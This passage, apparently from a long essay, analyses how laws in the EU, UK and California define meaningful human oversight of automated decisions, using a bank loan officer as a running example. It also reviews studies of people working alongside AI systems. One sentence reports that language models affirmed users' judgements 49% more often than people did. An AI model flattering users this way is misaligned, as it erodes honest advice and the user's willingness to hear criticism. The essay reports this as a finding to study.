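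An officer may have authority and competence but never use them, so it also matters how strongly the score influences her. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sells its scores to lenders. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor report from SCHUFA. The Court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the applicant might have been unable to hold either organisation responsible, because SCHUFA did not refuse the loan and the lender did not calculate the score. Corrêa and colleagues take the judgment to mean that human involvement must be significant and able to influence the outcome.

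It can be hard to tell whether a lender draws strongly on a score. The résumé screeners in the University of Washington study followed their system much more closely than the professionals in the Joint Research Centre study followed theirs. But both groups had the power to disagree, so the difference would not have appeared in their job descriptions. An organisation could measure how often its officers depart from the score, but even this is ambiguous, because an officer who studied every file carefully would still agree with a good system most of the time. If she recorded her opinion before she saw the score, that would be better evidence that it was her own.

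Another judgment concerns the software that searches airline passenger records for possible criminals. According to Corrêa and colleagues, the Court decided that governments must give the officers who review the matches clear and precise rules, so that they respect privacy, data protection and non-discrimination. The decision fairly directly supports using human review against bias. It is also in some tension with the idea that human reviewers are valuable because they can look beyond the rules. The Court may still have been wise to require rules, since an officer who judged passengers by instinct could easily add her own bias.

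### The UK: when adding a person removes a right

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the use of personal data to evaluate someone or predict things about them.

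In draft guidance in March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, said the law had moved from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Otherwise, a British bank can generally let a system refuse a loan without human involvement if the bank gives the applicant four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention on request, and a way to contest the result.

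This amounts to review on request, which does nothing for people who never ask. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the Act and the government's commercial outlook had "decimated" protection against automated decisions, according to Computer Weekly.

The safeguards apply only to decisions taken without meaningful human involvement. Suppose two people miss payments for the same reason. A system refuses one of them automatically, so he has the right to tell the bank about his father and ask a person to review the decision. A loan officer refuses the other after reading his file attentively for ten minutes without speaking to him. The new articles give this second applicant no right to explain himself or contest the refusal, even though the missing explanation may matter just as much in his case. Lawmakers seem to have assumed that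 a person who takes part in a decision already provides what the safeguards are meant to secure. That may be true of responsibility, since the officer can give her reasons, but it is much less likely to be true of empathy if she never hears from the applicant.

A bank therefore has two reasons to employ a reviewer, and they are easy to confuse. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide by a London local government body and a law firm, observes that human review determines whether a decision counts as solely automated, and that the law may also require review in its own right. For the first reason, employing a reviewer can take a decision out of the special rules. LOTI advises that review be "timely, meaningful, and competent" and more than a token gesture, but a bank that mainly wanted to avoid the safeguards would want to know the minimum review that would qualify. The Act lets ministers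 settle this through regulations specifying cases that do or do not involve meaningful human involvement.

Employers may also be making solely automated decisions without realising it. The ICO spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026, and Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean* quotes its conclusion that many were probably relying on such decisions. If so, the rejected candidates were entitled to safeguards that the employers had not offered them.

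The Act has different rules for the police and the intelligence services. Police can withhold the four safeguards for certain reasons, such as avoiding harm to an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable with a person meaningfully involved. A suspect who does not know about the decision cannot challenge it, so the reviewer has to look for mistakes on his behalf. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer could have intervened but never looked at it, which serves none of the three aims very well.

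### Must officials ask whether the system works?

Public authorities in Britain may have a further duty even where a person makes the decision. Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, derives it from a 1976 judgment about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The education secretary had ordered the council to go ahead with replacing its grammar schools because he doubted it could select pupils for them in time without the teachers' help, but he had not found out whether it could. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it.

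Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation may therefore need to inquire into the system as well as the case. A caseworker's department would have to know whether a fraud score was suitable for the decision and how reliable it was, as well as checking that the claimant's name and income were correct. This inquiry would give an overseer some of the knowledge she needs before anyone can fairly blame her. The authority would also find it harder to excuse a bad decision by saying that nobody understood the software.

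Courts mostly let the authority decide what to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test can cope, because the more officials rely on a system, the more they need information about it to decide rationally. The duty is part of public law, so the applicant refused by a private bank could not use it.

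The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, asked for stronger rules in September 2026, including an AI bill and a new regulator (*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the committee's view that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

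An officer who sees the score before she opens the file might fail the committee's test, even if she has full authority to override the score. The committee also thinks the law lets powerful developers pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm. This is a stronger commitment to responsibility than current British law contains, but it is only a proposal. Privacy International, a campaign group that gave evidence to the committee, reports that the government missed its deadline to respond and has made no commitments.

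### California: finding evidence that supports the machine

California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947 (described in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act*, 2026), has a narrower subject and requires more of the reviewer. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, work samples or witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

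The word "primarily" covers some decisions that "solely" would exclude. Under SB 947, the law still applies if the employer mostly relied on the system, even if a manager signed off on the decision.

The duty to corroborate also gives the reviewer a definite task. Having the authority to disagree is not enough to comply. The manager must look for evidence that supports the output, and cannot use the output if he finds none. In effect, the law sets the threshold for an override by requiring evidence that the system is right, rather than evidence that it is wrong. This should protect workers from wrongful dismissal, while also letting off some whom the system was right about.

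SmarterArticles points out that a reviewer may end up checking a machine against the machine's own numbers. For example, if a warehouse system flags a worker as slow and her personnel file consists mainly of the system's earlier warnings, the file will appear to confirm the flag. Talking to her supervisor would be a better check, because the supervisor may know that her scanner kept breaking down.

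Supporters of the law described its purpose differently. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the union federation that sponsored it, said it meant "that bosses should have souls". But the reviewer's duty to corroborate only requires evidence, so an unsympathetic manager with good records could satisfy it. The law also does little to let workers demand an account. They receive a notice afterwards with someone to contact, and can request a description of the data used, but they cannot sue under the law, and the penalty is at most $500 per violation. An earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they used to make decisions about them.

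Colorado's SB26-189 takes another approach to disguised automation. Its November 2026 rules presume that an AI score influenced the decision, so the applicant doesn't have to prove what a loan officer was thinking, which is rarely possible. This presumption fits the evidence that people can follow a recommendation while believing it mattered little to their decision.

### How the texts compare

| Law | Who is protected | What the human must do | Which reasons the text supports |
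|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Anyone whose health, safety or fundamental rights a high-risk system endangers | Monitor the system, with the knowledge and authority to override or stop it | Mainly bias mitigation and safety; responsibility in part; empathy only by way of dignity |
| GDPR, Article 22 | People subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means | Intervene when the person asks, with the authority and competence to change the decision | Responsibility, and empathy if the reviewer listens; bias mitigation less directly |
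| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | The same group, though the law now permits more of these decisions | Intervene when the person asks | The same reasons, but only for people who use their rights |
| California SB 947 | Workers facing discipline or dismissal | Corroborate the output with other evidence, or discard it | Mainly catching errors; responsibility in part; empathy hardly at all |

Empathy has the weakest support. This is understandable, because a court would struggle to decide whether an officer had put herself in the applicant's place, though it can check whether she had authority or looked at a personnel file. Lawmakers can require a hearing more easily than understanding, so the right to make representations is probably the most useful thing they can offer.

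Lawmakers have been more willing to restrict AI that infers people's feelings. The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions. A companion law to SB 947 will ban workplace surveillance tools that use AI to infer employees' emotional states. The Joint Committee on Human Rights also wants to prohibit AI for "emotional inference", as Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*. These bans protect privacy and prevent manipulation. They also mean that an employer who wants to notice when someone is struggling after a bereavement will often have to rely on a person.

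### Does the AI Act serve all three aims?

Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the AI Act only partly serves non-discrimination, accountability and empathy. They find four weaknesses, and the official text supports some of these findings better than others.

They object most to how the Act divides the work. The provider decides which oversight measures a system needs, and the deployer largely carries them out. But the provider may know little about where the system will be used. A software company could design sensible warnings for salaried loan applicants and never learn that a bank using its system lends mostly to seasonal workers. The bank's loan officer might then miss discrimination that better warnings would have revealed, and the bank might have to answer for the provider's choice. Once the system is in use, providers must monitor it and deployers must report certain risks to them,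 but the Act does not require the two to talk before it first goes into use, when changes would be easiest.

The Act also gives little detail on how an organisation should arrange oversight. Article 14 concentrates on technical measures, such as the interface. Corrêa and colleagues fear that too much of the burden will fall on the overseer, whom they call the "last and weakest link". Article 26 does require deployers to take organisational measures, but only to make sure that they follow the provider's instructions. It otherwise leaves them free to organise their own resources. Corrêa and colleagues argue that this freedom implies a duty to specify and test the overseer's tasks. Such a duty would be good, but it is their interpretation, and a bank's lawyers could easily read the same words as letting the bank decide for itself.

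A third weakness is that the Act treats explanations as an aid to oversight without addressing the risk that they also make people trust a faulty system or stop looking for facts outside the file. It does require that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, and Corrêa and colleagues would extend overseers' training to other psychological effects of working with AI. Awareness may not help much, however, since the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no visible effect. Having the officer form her own view before she sees the score might do more, but the bank cannot easily arrange this if the provider's software displays the score as soon as she opens a file. Corrêa and colleagues therefore want providers to build interfaces that let deployers choose when the output appears.

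Finally, the Act does not guarantee the overseer enough time. This most directly affects bias mitigation and empathy, because an officer in a hurry cannot compare an odd score with similar cases or find out why an applicant fell behind.

### The case for a general rule

The obvious defence of the AI Act's generality is that it has to cover very different systems, including those used for exam scoring, robot-assisted surgery, recruitment and credit. Two minutes might be plenty to check one exam answer but far too little to decide on a mortgage, and a surgeon may have to intervene within a second. Article 14 therefore requires oversight to be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context, and leaves the details to others. Corrêa and colleagues accept that the Act could not set a specific review period, and that sector-specific laws can fill the gap.

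They reply that it could still have required "sufficient time", which is no vaguer than the "necessary support" that Article 26 already requires. A court might well decide that support includes time, and then a bank that allowed two minutes for each mortgage application would already be breaking the law. But an officer who complained about her quota would have a stronger case if the law mentioned time explicitly.

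The defence works less well for the division of roles. Requiring providers and deployers to discuss oversight before a system goes into use would make as much sense for a hospital as for a bank, so the variety of uses does not explain why the Act omits this requirement, but cost might. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment merely postponed the problem. A small provider with hundreds of customers could find it expensive to consult each of them. A standard questionnaire about the deployer's customers and working conditions would be much cheaper, but the provider would learn less from it.

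A general rule also needs details, and the EU expected technical standards to supply much of them. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. But the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). When the timeline was updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the rules. If the other standards are not ready by December 2027, each bank will have to work out for itself how much time, training and authority its loan officers need.

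## Where do the three aims support each other, and where do they conflict?

A bank's loan officer needs much the same things for all three aims: time, knowledge, authority to depart from the score, and enough independence to disagree with it. Without time, for example, she cannot investigate an odd score, work out her own reasons for a refusal or talk to an applicant.

These conditions overlap with those that Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility. Crootof and colleagues give a similar list, and so does Melanie Fink's chapter on the AI Act, as described by Leiden University (2026). Crick adds contestability, which means that a decision can be challenged. This depends on what the applicant can do as well as on the officer.

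However, the aims require different kinds of knowledge. To catch bias, the officer has to know where the system goes wrong and how different groups fare. To answer for a refusal, she has to know the reasons for it. To allow for someone's circumstances, she has to know something about his life. A day's training on the software would help mainly with catching bias.

The three aims also require different amounts of authority. Crootof and colleagues point out that someone assigned to correct errors must be able to change the result, while someone assigned to justify it needs insight into the decision but no power over it. Empathy also needs authority if it is to help anyone. The teacher whose exam board allows no extensions can sympathise with a student but can't grant more time.

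An overseer's judgement may not be independent of the system's output, even when the overseer forms it first. *Interactive workshop* (2025), from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, describes an exercise in which participants played developers, overseers and affected people in two real cases, one from healthcare and one from welfare. After learning what had happened, participants observed that developers had built both systems on the overseers' biased intuitions. Similarly, if a bank trains its system on its officers' past decisions, an officer's judgement may match the score because both contain the same mistake, even if the officer judged the file before seeing the score.

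Overseers can also lose their knowledge and independence over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI systems weakens the thinking skills that overseers need. A loan officer who has not assessed a loan by herself for five years might be worse at spotting errors, giving reasons and asking applicants the right questions.

### Bias mitigation and empathy

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 19 experts to examine how German lenders use discretion in consumer loans of up to about a million euros. The banks' systems mark each application green, yellow or red. Front-desk staff are generally expected to approve green applications and refuse red ones, while yellow ones go to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the system's recommendation. Staff can also bypass the system if an applicant's situation does not fit its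 data fields.

One interviewee recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave, which went through because an employee suggested handling everything manually. Another described a man who had taken a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment could cover the gap, but the system registered only that he had no income.

In the parental leave case, attention to circumstances also helps prevent discrimination. A system that cannot account for parental leave probably disadvantages women, who take more of it than men. An officer who hears about enough such cases may discover a bias that nobody thought to test for.

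But staff can use the same discretion against an applicant. An adviser told Züger and colleagues that someone in the credit department had wanted to refuse a sound customer because the bank had once had a default in the same sector. Another interviewee said that one lender rejects applications that look good on paper if an employee has a bad gut feeling about them. People also tend to empathise more with those who resemble them, so an officer may make exceptions mostly for people like her.

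Even an impartial officer can widen a gap in refusal rates between groups if applicants from one group are more likely to ask for a hearing. Suppose the bank has 500 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 people from group A but only 20 from group B ask to see her. If one conversation in four gives her a good reason to reverse a refusal, she grants loans to 15 people in group A and 5 in group B. Every reversal is right, but the refusal rate falls by three percentage points in group A and by only one in group B.

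The bank could reduce this problem by turning good exceptions into rules. Once one officer accepts that a severance payment can cover the months before a pension starts, the bank can tell every officer to accept this and add a field for it to the application form. This would help people who never thought to mention their severance payment. Crootof and colleagues warn that if an organisation tailors decisions to individuals by default, it loses the fairness of treating like cases alike, along with some of the efficiency and accuracy it wanted from the system.

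Written rules can also limit discretion. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) find it paradoxical that organisations introduce oversight to add discretion and then reduce that oversight to an algorithm-like procedure. They prefer to see a rule as a model that people adapt to new situations, so that recognising an exception is part of applying the rule well. A bank could follow their advice and still require a written reason for each exception. The reason would help the next officer recognise a similar case, and an analyst could check whether the bank made such exceptions equally often for different groups.

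### Bias mitigation and responsibility

An organisation can sometimes improve decisions by giving people fewer choices. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people played a game about containing a wildfire. An AI agent scored every possible move, and the software let players choose only moves that scored close enough to the best. Players with this help did about 30% better than players without it, and over 2% better than the AI agent playing alone.

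The small gain over the AI agent presumably came from the choices the software left to players, since they could only have copied the agent if the software had always left just the agent's top-ranked move. This matters for responsibility because, in the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people felt less responsible only when they had a single option. An organisation may therefore be able to improve results by narrowing people's choices considerably before this weakens responsibility.

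A loan officer has less room for this. If she can only approve or refuse, removing either option makes the decision for her. Narrowing makes more sense if she is choosing a loan's size and repayment period, because the software could rule out terms the applicant probably could not afford. She could then answer for her choice among the remaining terms, but not for the exclusion of the others.

Someone else would have to answer for that, most naturally the manager who decided how far the software should narrow the range. The manager should also check whether the software removes good offers more often for one group than for another, because better average results would not show this and the officer could not correct it.

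Making people morally responsible for decisions can also reduce accuracy. A bank that gives its officers wide authority, so that they can answer for their decisions, will have to accept some of their mistakes. Crootof and colleagues say it is debatable whether protecting dignity justifies a large loss of accuracy, and that such a loss is probably a problem if the person is there only to absorb liability.

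### Responsibility and empathy

Fear of blame can stop an overseer from acting on what she understands about a person. Crootof and colleagues describe how many American states responded to the opioid crisis by requiring doctors and pharmacists to consult an algorithm before prescribing or dispensing controlled drugs. Researchers worry that the algorithm is biased against women and mistakes cancer patients for people who go from doctor to doctor to collect drugs. Appriss, the company that created it, insisted that its NarxCare score was not a substitute for a doctor's diagnosis. But a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing, so she may be afraid to help a patient even when she understands that he is in pain.

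Züger and colleagues suggest that loan staff face a milder version of this pressure. Employees who fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision may examine each decision for longer, but may also be less willing to go against the system's recommendation. A bonus for accurate forecasts also encourages more caution than a bonus for the total amount lent.

The officer is likely to fear wrongly approving a loan more than wrongly refusing one. If she approves a loan against the score and the borrower defaults, the bank can blame her for the loss, but if she upholds a wrongful refusal, the applicant usually goes away and nobody finds out. It is therefore safest for her to agree with refusals, even when she believes the applicant's explanation.

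Having to answer to the applicant encourages empathy, because an officer who must give reasons for a refusal will want to know why the applicant missed his payments. Crafa and Scantamburlo draw on a view of responsibility as a willingness to understand other people's concerns and rethink one's own goals in response. Someone who is responsible in this sense already does much of what people want from empathy.

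It therefore matters who holds the officer accountable, and for what. If the bank penalized her only for defaults, it would discourage her from listening to applicants. If it also re-examined a random sample of the refusals she upheld, she would have a reason to be as careful about refusing loans as about approving them. These checks would also make her less likely to give in to applicants who argued with her and overlook those who did not.

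### How one officer could spend her week

Suppose the bank's system makes 1,000 loan decisions a week, 200 of them refusals, and one officer oversees them all. If she works 40 hours a week without breaks, she has 2,400 minutes. The table shows five ways she could use that time.

| Use of 2,400 minutes | What she can do | Aim it serves best | What she neglects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes on each of 1,000 decisions | Spot an obvious slip, such as a wrong age, and sign | Bias mitigation, but only for glaring errors | Anything that takes longer to notice or explain |
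| 12 minutes on each of the 200 decisions nearest the cut-off | Study the cases in which the system is least certain | Bias mitigation, for individual errors | Confident mistakes |
| 12 minutes on each of 200 refusals | Form her own reasons and write them down | Responsibility | Loans that the bank should have refused, and facts missing from the file |
| 80 half-hour conversations | Learn about applicants' circumstances | Empathy | The other 920 applicants |
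| All 2,400 minutes on comparing groups | Look for patterns across many weeks of decisions | Bias mitigation, for group differences | Every individual case |

Giving every decision 2.4 minutes may look fairest because everyone gets the same attention. It also puts her name on each decision, but she would struggle to defend many of them as her own. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) tested a more extreme version of this job. They gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

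Participants were more positive about looking for the system's particular weaknesses or concentrating on borderline answers. Some also liked to focus on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which is understandable but a poor way to find unfairness. A loan officer who could choose her own files might likewise leave the complicated ones to the system.

She may catch more errors by concentrating her time on borderline cases. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 decisions are wrong, and 60 of those are among the 200 nearest the cut-off. If she catches one error in five when she spends 2.4 minutes on every decision, she corrects 20. If she catches half when she spends 12 minutes on each borderline case, she corrects 30, although she cannot find the other 40. Her own mistakes would reduce both figures. The advantage would disappear if the errors were spread evenly, because only 20 would then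 be near the cut-off and she would correct 10.

The 80 conversations would serve empathy best, but the bank would have to decide who gets them. If it waited for people to ask, it would favour the confident and well informed. If it chose 80 of the 200 refused applicants at random, each would have a 40% chance of a conversation, but the officer would spend many of her half-hours with people whose circumstances made no difference. Asking in every refusal letter whether there was anything the bank should know might help her choose better.

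Hearing all 1,000 applicants for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or a 40-hour week for twelve and a half officers. Clyde raises the same objection as Matthias, that an organisation with enough reviewers to make every decision their own would not need automation. The objection is serious for a bank that wants one officer to serve all three aims, but less so for one willing to let some decisions go without individual review.

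### Nine roles for a human in the loop

Lawmakers often leave such choices to the organisation or the officer because they have not decided what purpose the human should serve. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop can play. One person can have several of these roles, and only some of them relate to the three aims.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Related aim |
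|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Correct errors and bias, and adapt the output to the situation | Bias mitigation; empathy, where the situation is someone's personal circumstances |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Mainly safety |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision more acceptable | Responsibility |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | Empathy, and respect more generally |
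| Accountability | Bear liability or blame | Responsibility, if the person has real control |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation | None |
| Friction | Slow the process down | None directly, though a delay can leave time for all three |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | None |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Empathy, if the helper also listens |

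The corrective role covers two of the aims because correction can mean different things. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that assumes a blood transfusion will be available when it calculates the risk of a medical treatment. That assumption is sensible for most patients but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A doctor who knows her patient can correct the estimate, which makes it more accurate and respects his beliefs.

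Züger and colleagues found two jobs in German banks that the list does not quite cover. They propose a "special case handling" role for employees who recognise that an application does not fit the system and deal with it another way, as with the parents on leave. They would also extend the resilience role to cases where a working system hands over a decision because it is uncertain, for example by showing a yellow light. These jobs give the human a clear purpose and a limited number of cases. But the yellow light works only if the system detects its own uncertainty, so an application that it wrongly marks red with complete confidence will not reach the analyst that way.

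Crootof and colleagues warn against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they notice something an algorithm does badly and add a human to make up for it, assuming the two will combine their strengths. But pairing them creates new weaknesses, such as the person's need to stay alert while the machine does nearly everything. And unless policymakers state the human's role, nobody can design the job properly or judge whether the person is succeeding.

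Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, for example, used an automated system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. An audit later found that 93% of these accusations were wrong. When a human reviewed the case, 44% were still wrong. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole improvement. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a human in every fraud decision. If the purpose was to correct errors, reviewers who let through so many false accusations were not enough, but checking only that a human was involved would not reveal the problem.

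A stated role may also differ from the real one. Crootof and colleagues suspect that professionals who want to protect their jobs often argue that they are needed to catch errors. If errors were the real concern, improving the algorithm might be a better answer. They suggest that regulators require designers to state what they expect the human to do, with lighter scrutiny for those who defend their answer well and possible fines for those who refuse. A bank would then find it harder to describe its officer as a safeguard against bias if she was really there to sign.

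### One overseer or a division of work?

Once the bank has separated the aims, it can assign each one to a different person. An analyst could audit the system's decisions for bias, a named manager could be responsible for how the system works, and a hearing officer could listen to applicants who believe the system has overlooked something about them.

Each of these people would have what the job requires. The analyst would see enough decisions to compare groups, the manager could change the system or stop using it, and the hearing officer would have half an hour for each person and the power to reverse the decision. In the bank's example, the same 2,400 minutes a week could cover 300 minutes of auditing, 75 borderline files at 12 minutes each (900 minutes), and 40 half-hour hearings (1,200 minutes). The manager's time would be extra.

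Crootof and colleagues make similar suggestions for regulators who decide that a human in the loop is not worth the trouble. Risk assessments, performance measures and audits can help correct errors. Companies can disclose why they use an automated system and give the people affected reasons for its decisions, and a right to contest a decision can protect dignity. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends choosing the human's position according to the stakes: over the loop to approve the system, on the loop to monitor it, and in the loop for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. For example, a bank could have a person decide all large mortgages and a system decide small loans under supervision.

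A single overseer has some advantages that this division would lose. The applicant can explain himself to the person who decides, and she can ask a follow-up question when something in the file puzzles her. She may also make connections that specialists would miss. If three applicants in one week told her that the form had no place for seasonal income, she would understand why others she had never met scored low. An analyst might find the same pattern in the figures without knowing the reason.

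The choice therefore depends partly on scale. At a small lender with 80 applications a week, one well-trained officer could give each half an hour, though someone else would still need to compare her decisions over a longer period. At a bank with 1,000 a week, an officer who tried to do everything would probably do most of it badly.

### Does dividing the work scatter responsibility?

If the work is divided, each person may assume that somebody else is dealing with a problem. Crootof and colleagues complained that the 2021 draft of the AI Act divided duties between those who build a system and those who use it, so nobody was really responsible for the combination of human and machine. The final Act gives deployers more duties, but *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) finds that only the provider must enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, even though they develop it while working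 for the deployer.

The participants in AlgoSoc's workshop showed how easily this can happen. Every group, including those playing the developers, felt unable to prevent harm and assumed that the others had more information and control. The organisers had given all the groups the same information.

A 2017 collision shows the danger of shared control, in this case over a ship's steering. According to Crootof and colleagues, the captain of the destroyer USS John McCain had switched an unreliable navigation system to manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen at different stations transfer the steering between them without realising it. The screen showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed it was the wrong one. The ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, while those who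 had developed and deployed the technology faced no known consequences.

At the bank, the analyst might assume that the hearing officer will catch unfair refusals, while the hearing officer assumes that the analyst has checked the model. The applicant could then go from one to the other without finding anyone who could help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example from India, where a ration shop that used Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system, denied someone food and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility.

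Banks (2026) offers a possible reply in *Humans-around-the-loop*, arguing that the quality of oversight depends more on relationships between people than on the relationship between one person and a machine. On this relational account, an overseer's expertise develops through her dealings with others rather than belonging to her alone, much as a teacher is a teacher only in relation to students. Banks discusses relationships among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect.

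If she is right, several people can oversee a system well as long as they work together. The hearing officer would tell the analyst about the seasonal workers, the analyst would check how the system scored others like them, and the developers would explain how the model treated irregular income. No single overseer could do all of this, even with unlimited time.

Banks also notes that AI can damage these relationships. An officer who has a precise-looking score, or a fluent answer from a language model, may stop asking her colleagues for a second opinion. Banks cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did. An officer used to such agreement might become less willing to hear a colleague's criticism. Banks thinks professionals need to keep up their relationships with one another even, and perhaps especially, when these involve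 conflict.

The relational account explains how people in different jobs can notice more together, but it does not settle who must answer for a failure. The analyst, the officer and the developers could get on well and all regret a wrongful refusal without any of them having a duty to put it right. Gaube and colleagues argue that organisations must explicitly allocate tasks, with clear goals and responsibilities, to everyone involved in oversight. Züger and colleagues would also appoint someone to oversee the whole lending process and pass knowledge between the people involved. That person could be the named manager, if she had the authority to act on what she learned.

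Applicants need to know very little about this arrangement. The bank could give each of them one person to contact, who would have to find the right colleague and come back with an answer. The hearing officer, the analyst and the manager could meet for an hour each week to share their findings, which would leave time for two fewer hearings.

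## Do the reasons still hold when AI is more accurate than people?

Suppose the bank's system improves until it makes only 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. An officer reviews them all, catching half of the errors but wrongly overriding 5% of the correct decisions. She removes 10 errors and adds 49, leaving 59. A bank that cared only about accuracy would stop asking her to review each decision. A defender of the practice would have to show that real reviewers do better than this hypothetical one, or give a reason that does not depend on accuracy.

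### How well people and AI do together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. In more than 95% of the set-ups, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the loan officer does.

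When people were better at a task than the AI system, the two together outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the system was better, the two together did worse than the system alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement. If so, once a system becomes better than its reviewer, she has fewer errors to catch and is less able to spot them.

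Later trials gave doctors language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024 in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Access to a model barely changed their scores, although the model alone scored far higher.

One possible explanation was that the doctors did not know how to use it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) therefore customised GPT-4 to make its own assessment of each case, compare it with the doctor's and point out where they disagreed. The 70 clinicians in this trial did much better with AI than without it, and their scores with it were not significantly different from those of the AI system alone. The design closed most of the gap, but the doctors did not measurably improve on the system's performance.

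In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin conditions, then showed them an AI system's answers with sources and let them revise their own. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 errors and abandoned 23 correct answers. They could have done better by always adopting the system's answer, which was right in 171 cases where their first answer was wrong, and wrong in only 48 where their first answer was right.

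| Task | People alone | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Diagnosis (50 physicians) | 74% | 76% | About 90% |
| Diagnosis (70 clinicians) | 75% | 82% if AI gave the second opinion, 85% if the first | 87% or 90%, depending on which part of the paper one reads |
| Questions on skin conditions (46 physicians) | 70.8% | 82.6% | About 87.5% |

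The diagnosis rows give scores on a marking scheme, and the others give the share of correct answers. The hotel and bird figures come from a single set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an illustration. The combination beat both people alone and AI alone only in the bird task, where people alone were more accurate than AI alone.

The sources shown to the physicians also had a mixed effect. Physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the system's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the sources experimentally. Still, a loan officer who sees a wrong score beside a relevant-looking extract from a bank statement may be less likely to question it than if she saw the score alone.

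The most hopeful evidence for human involvement comes from *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), in which 101 generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Those who could consult GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those who could not, but leading models working alone did better than both groups. The doctors who consulted the model often left out its good suggestions. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model as they had used it, so the doctors evidently knew some things the model had missed.

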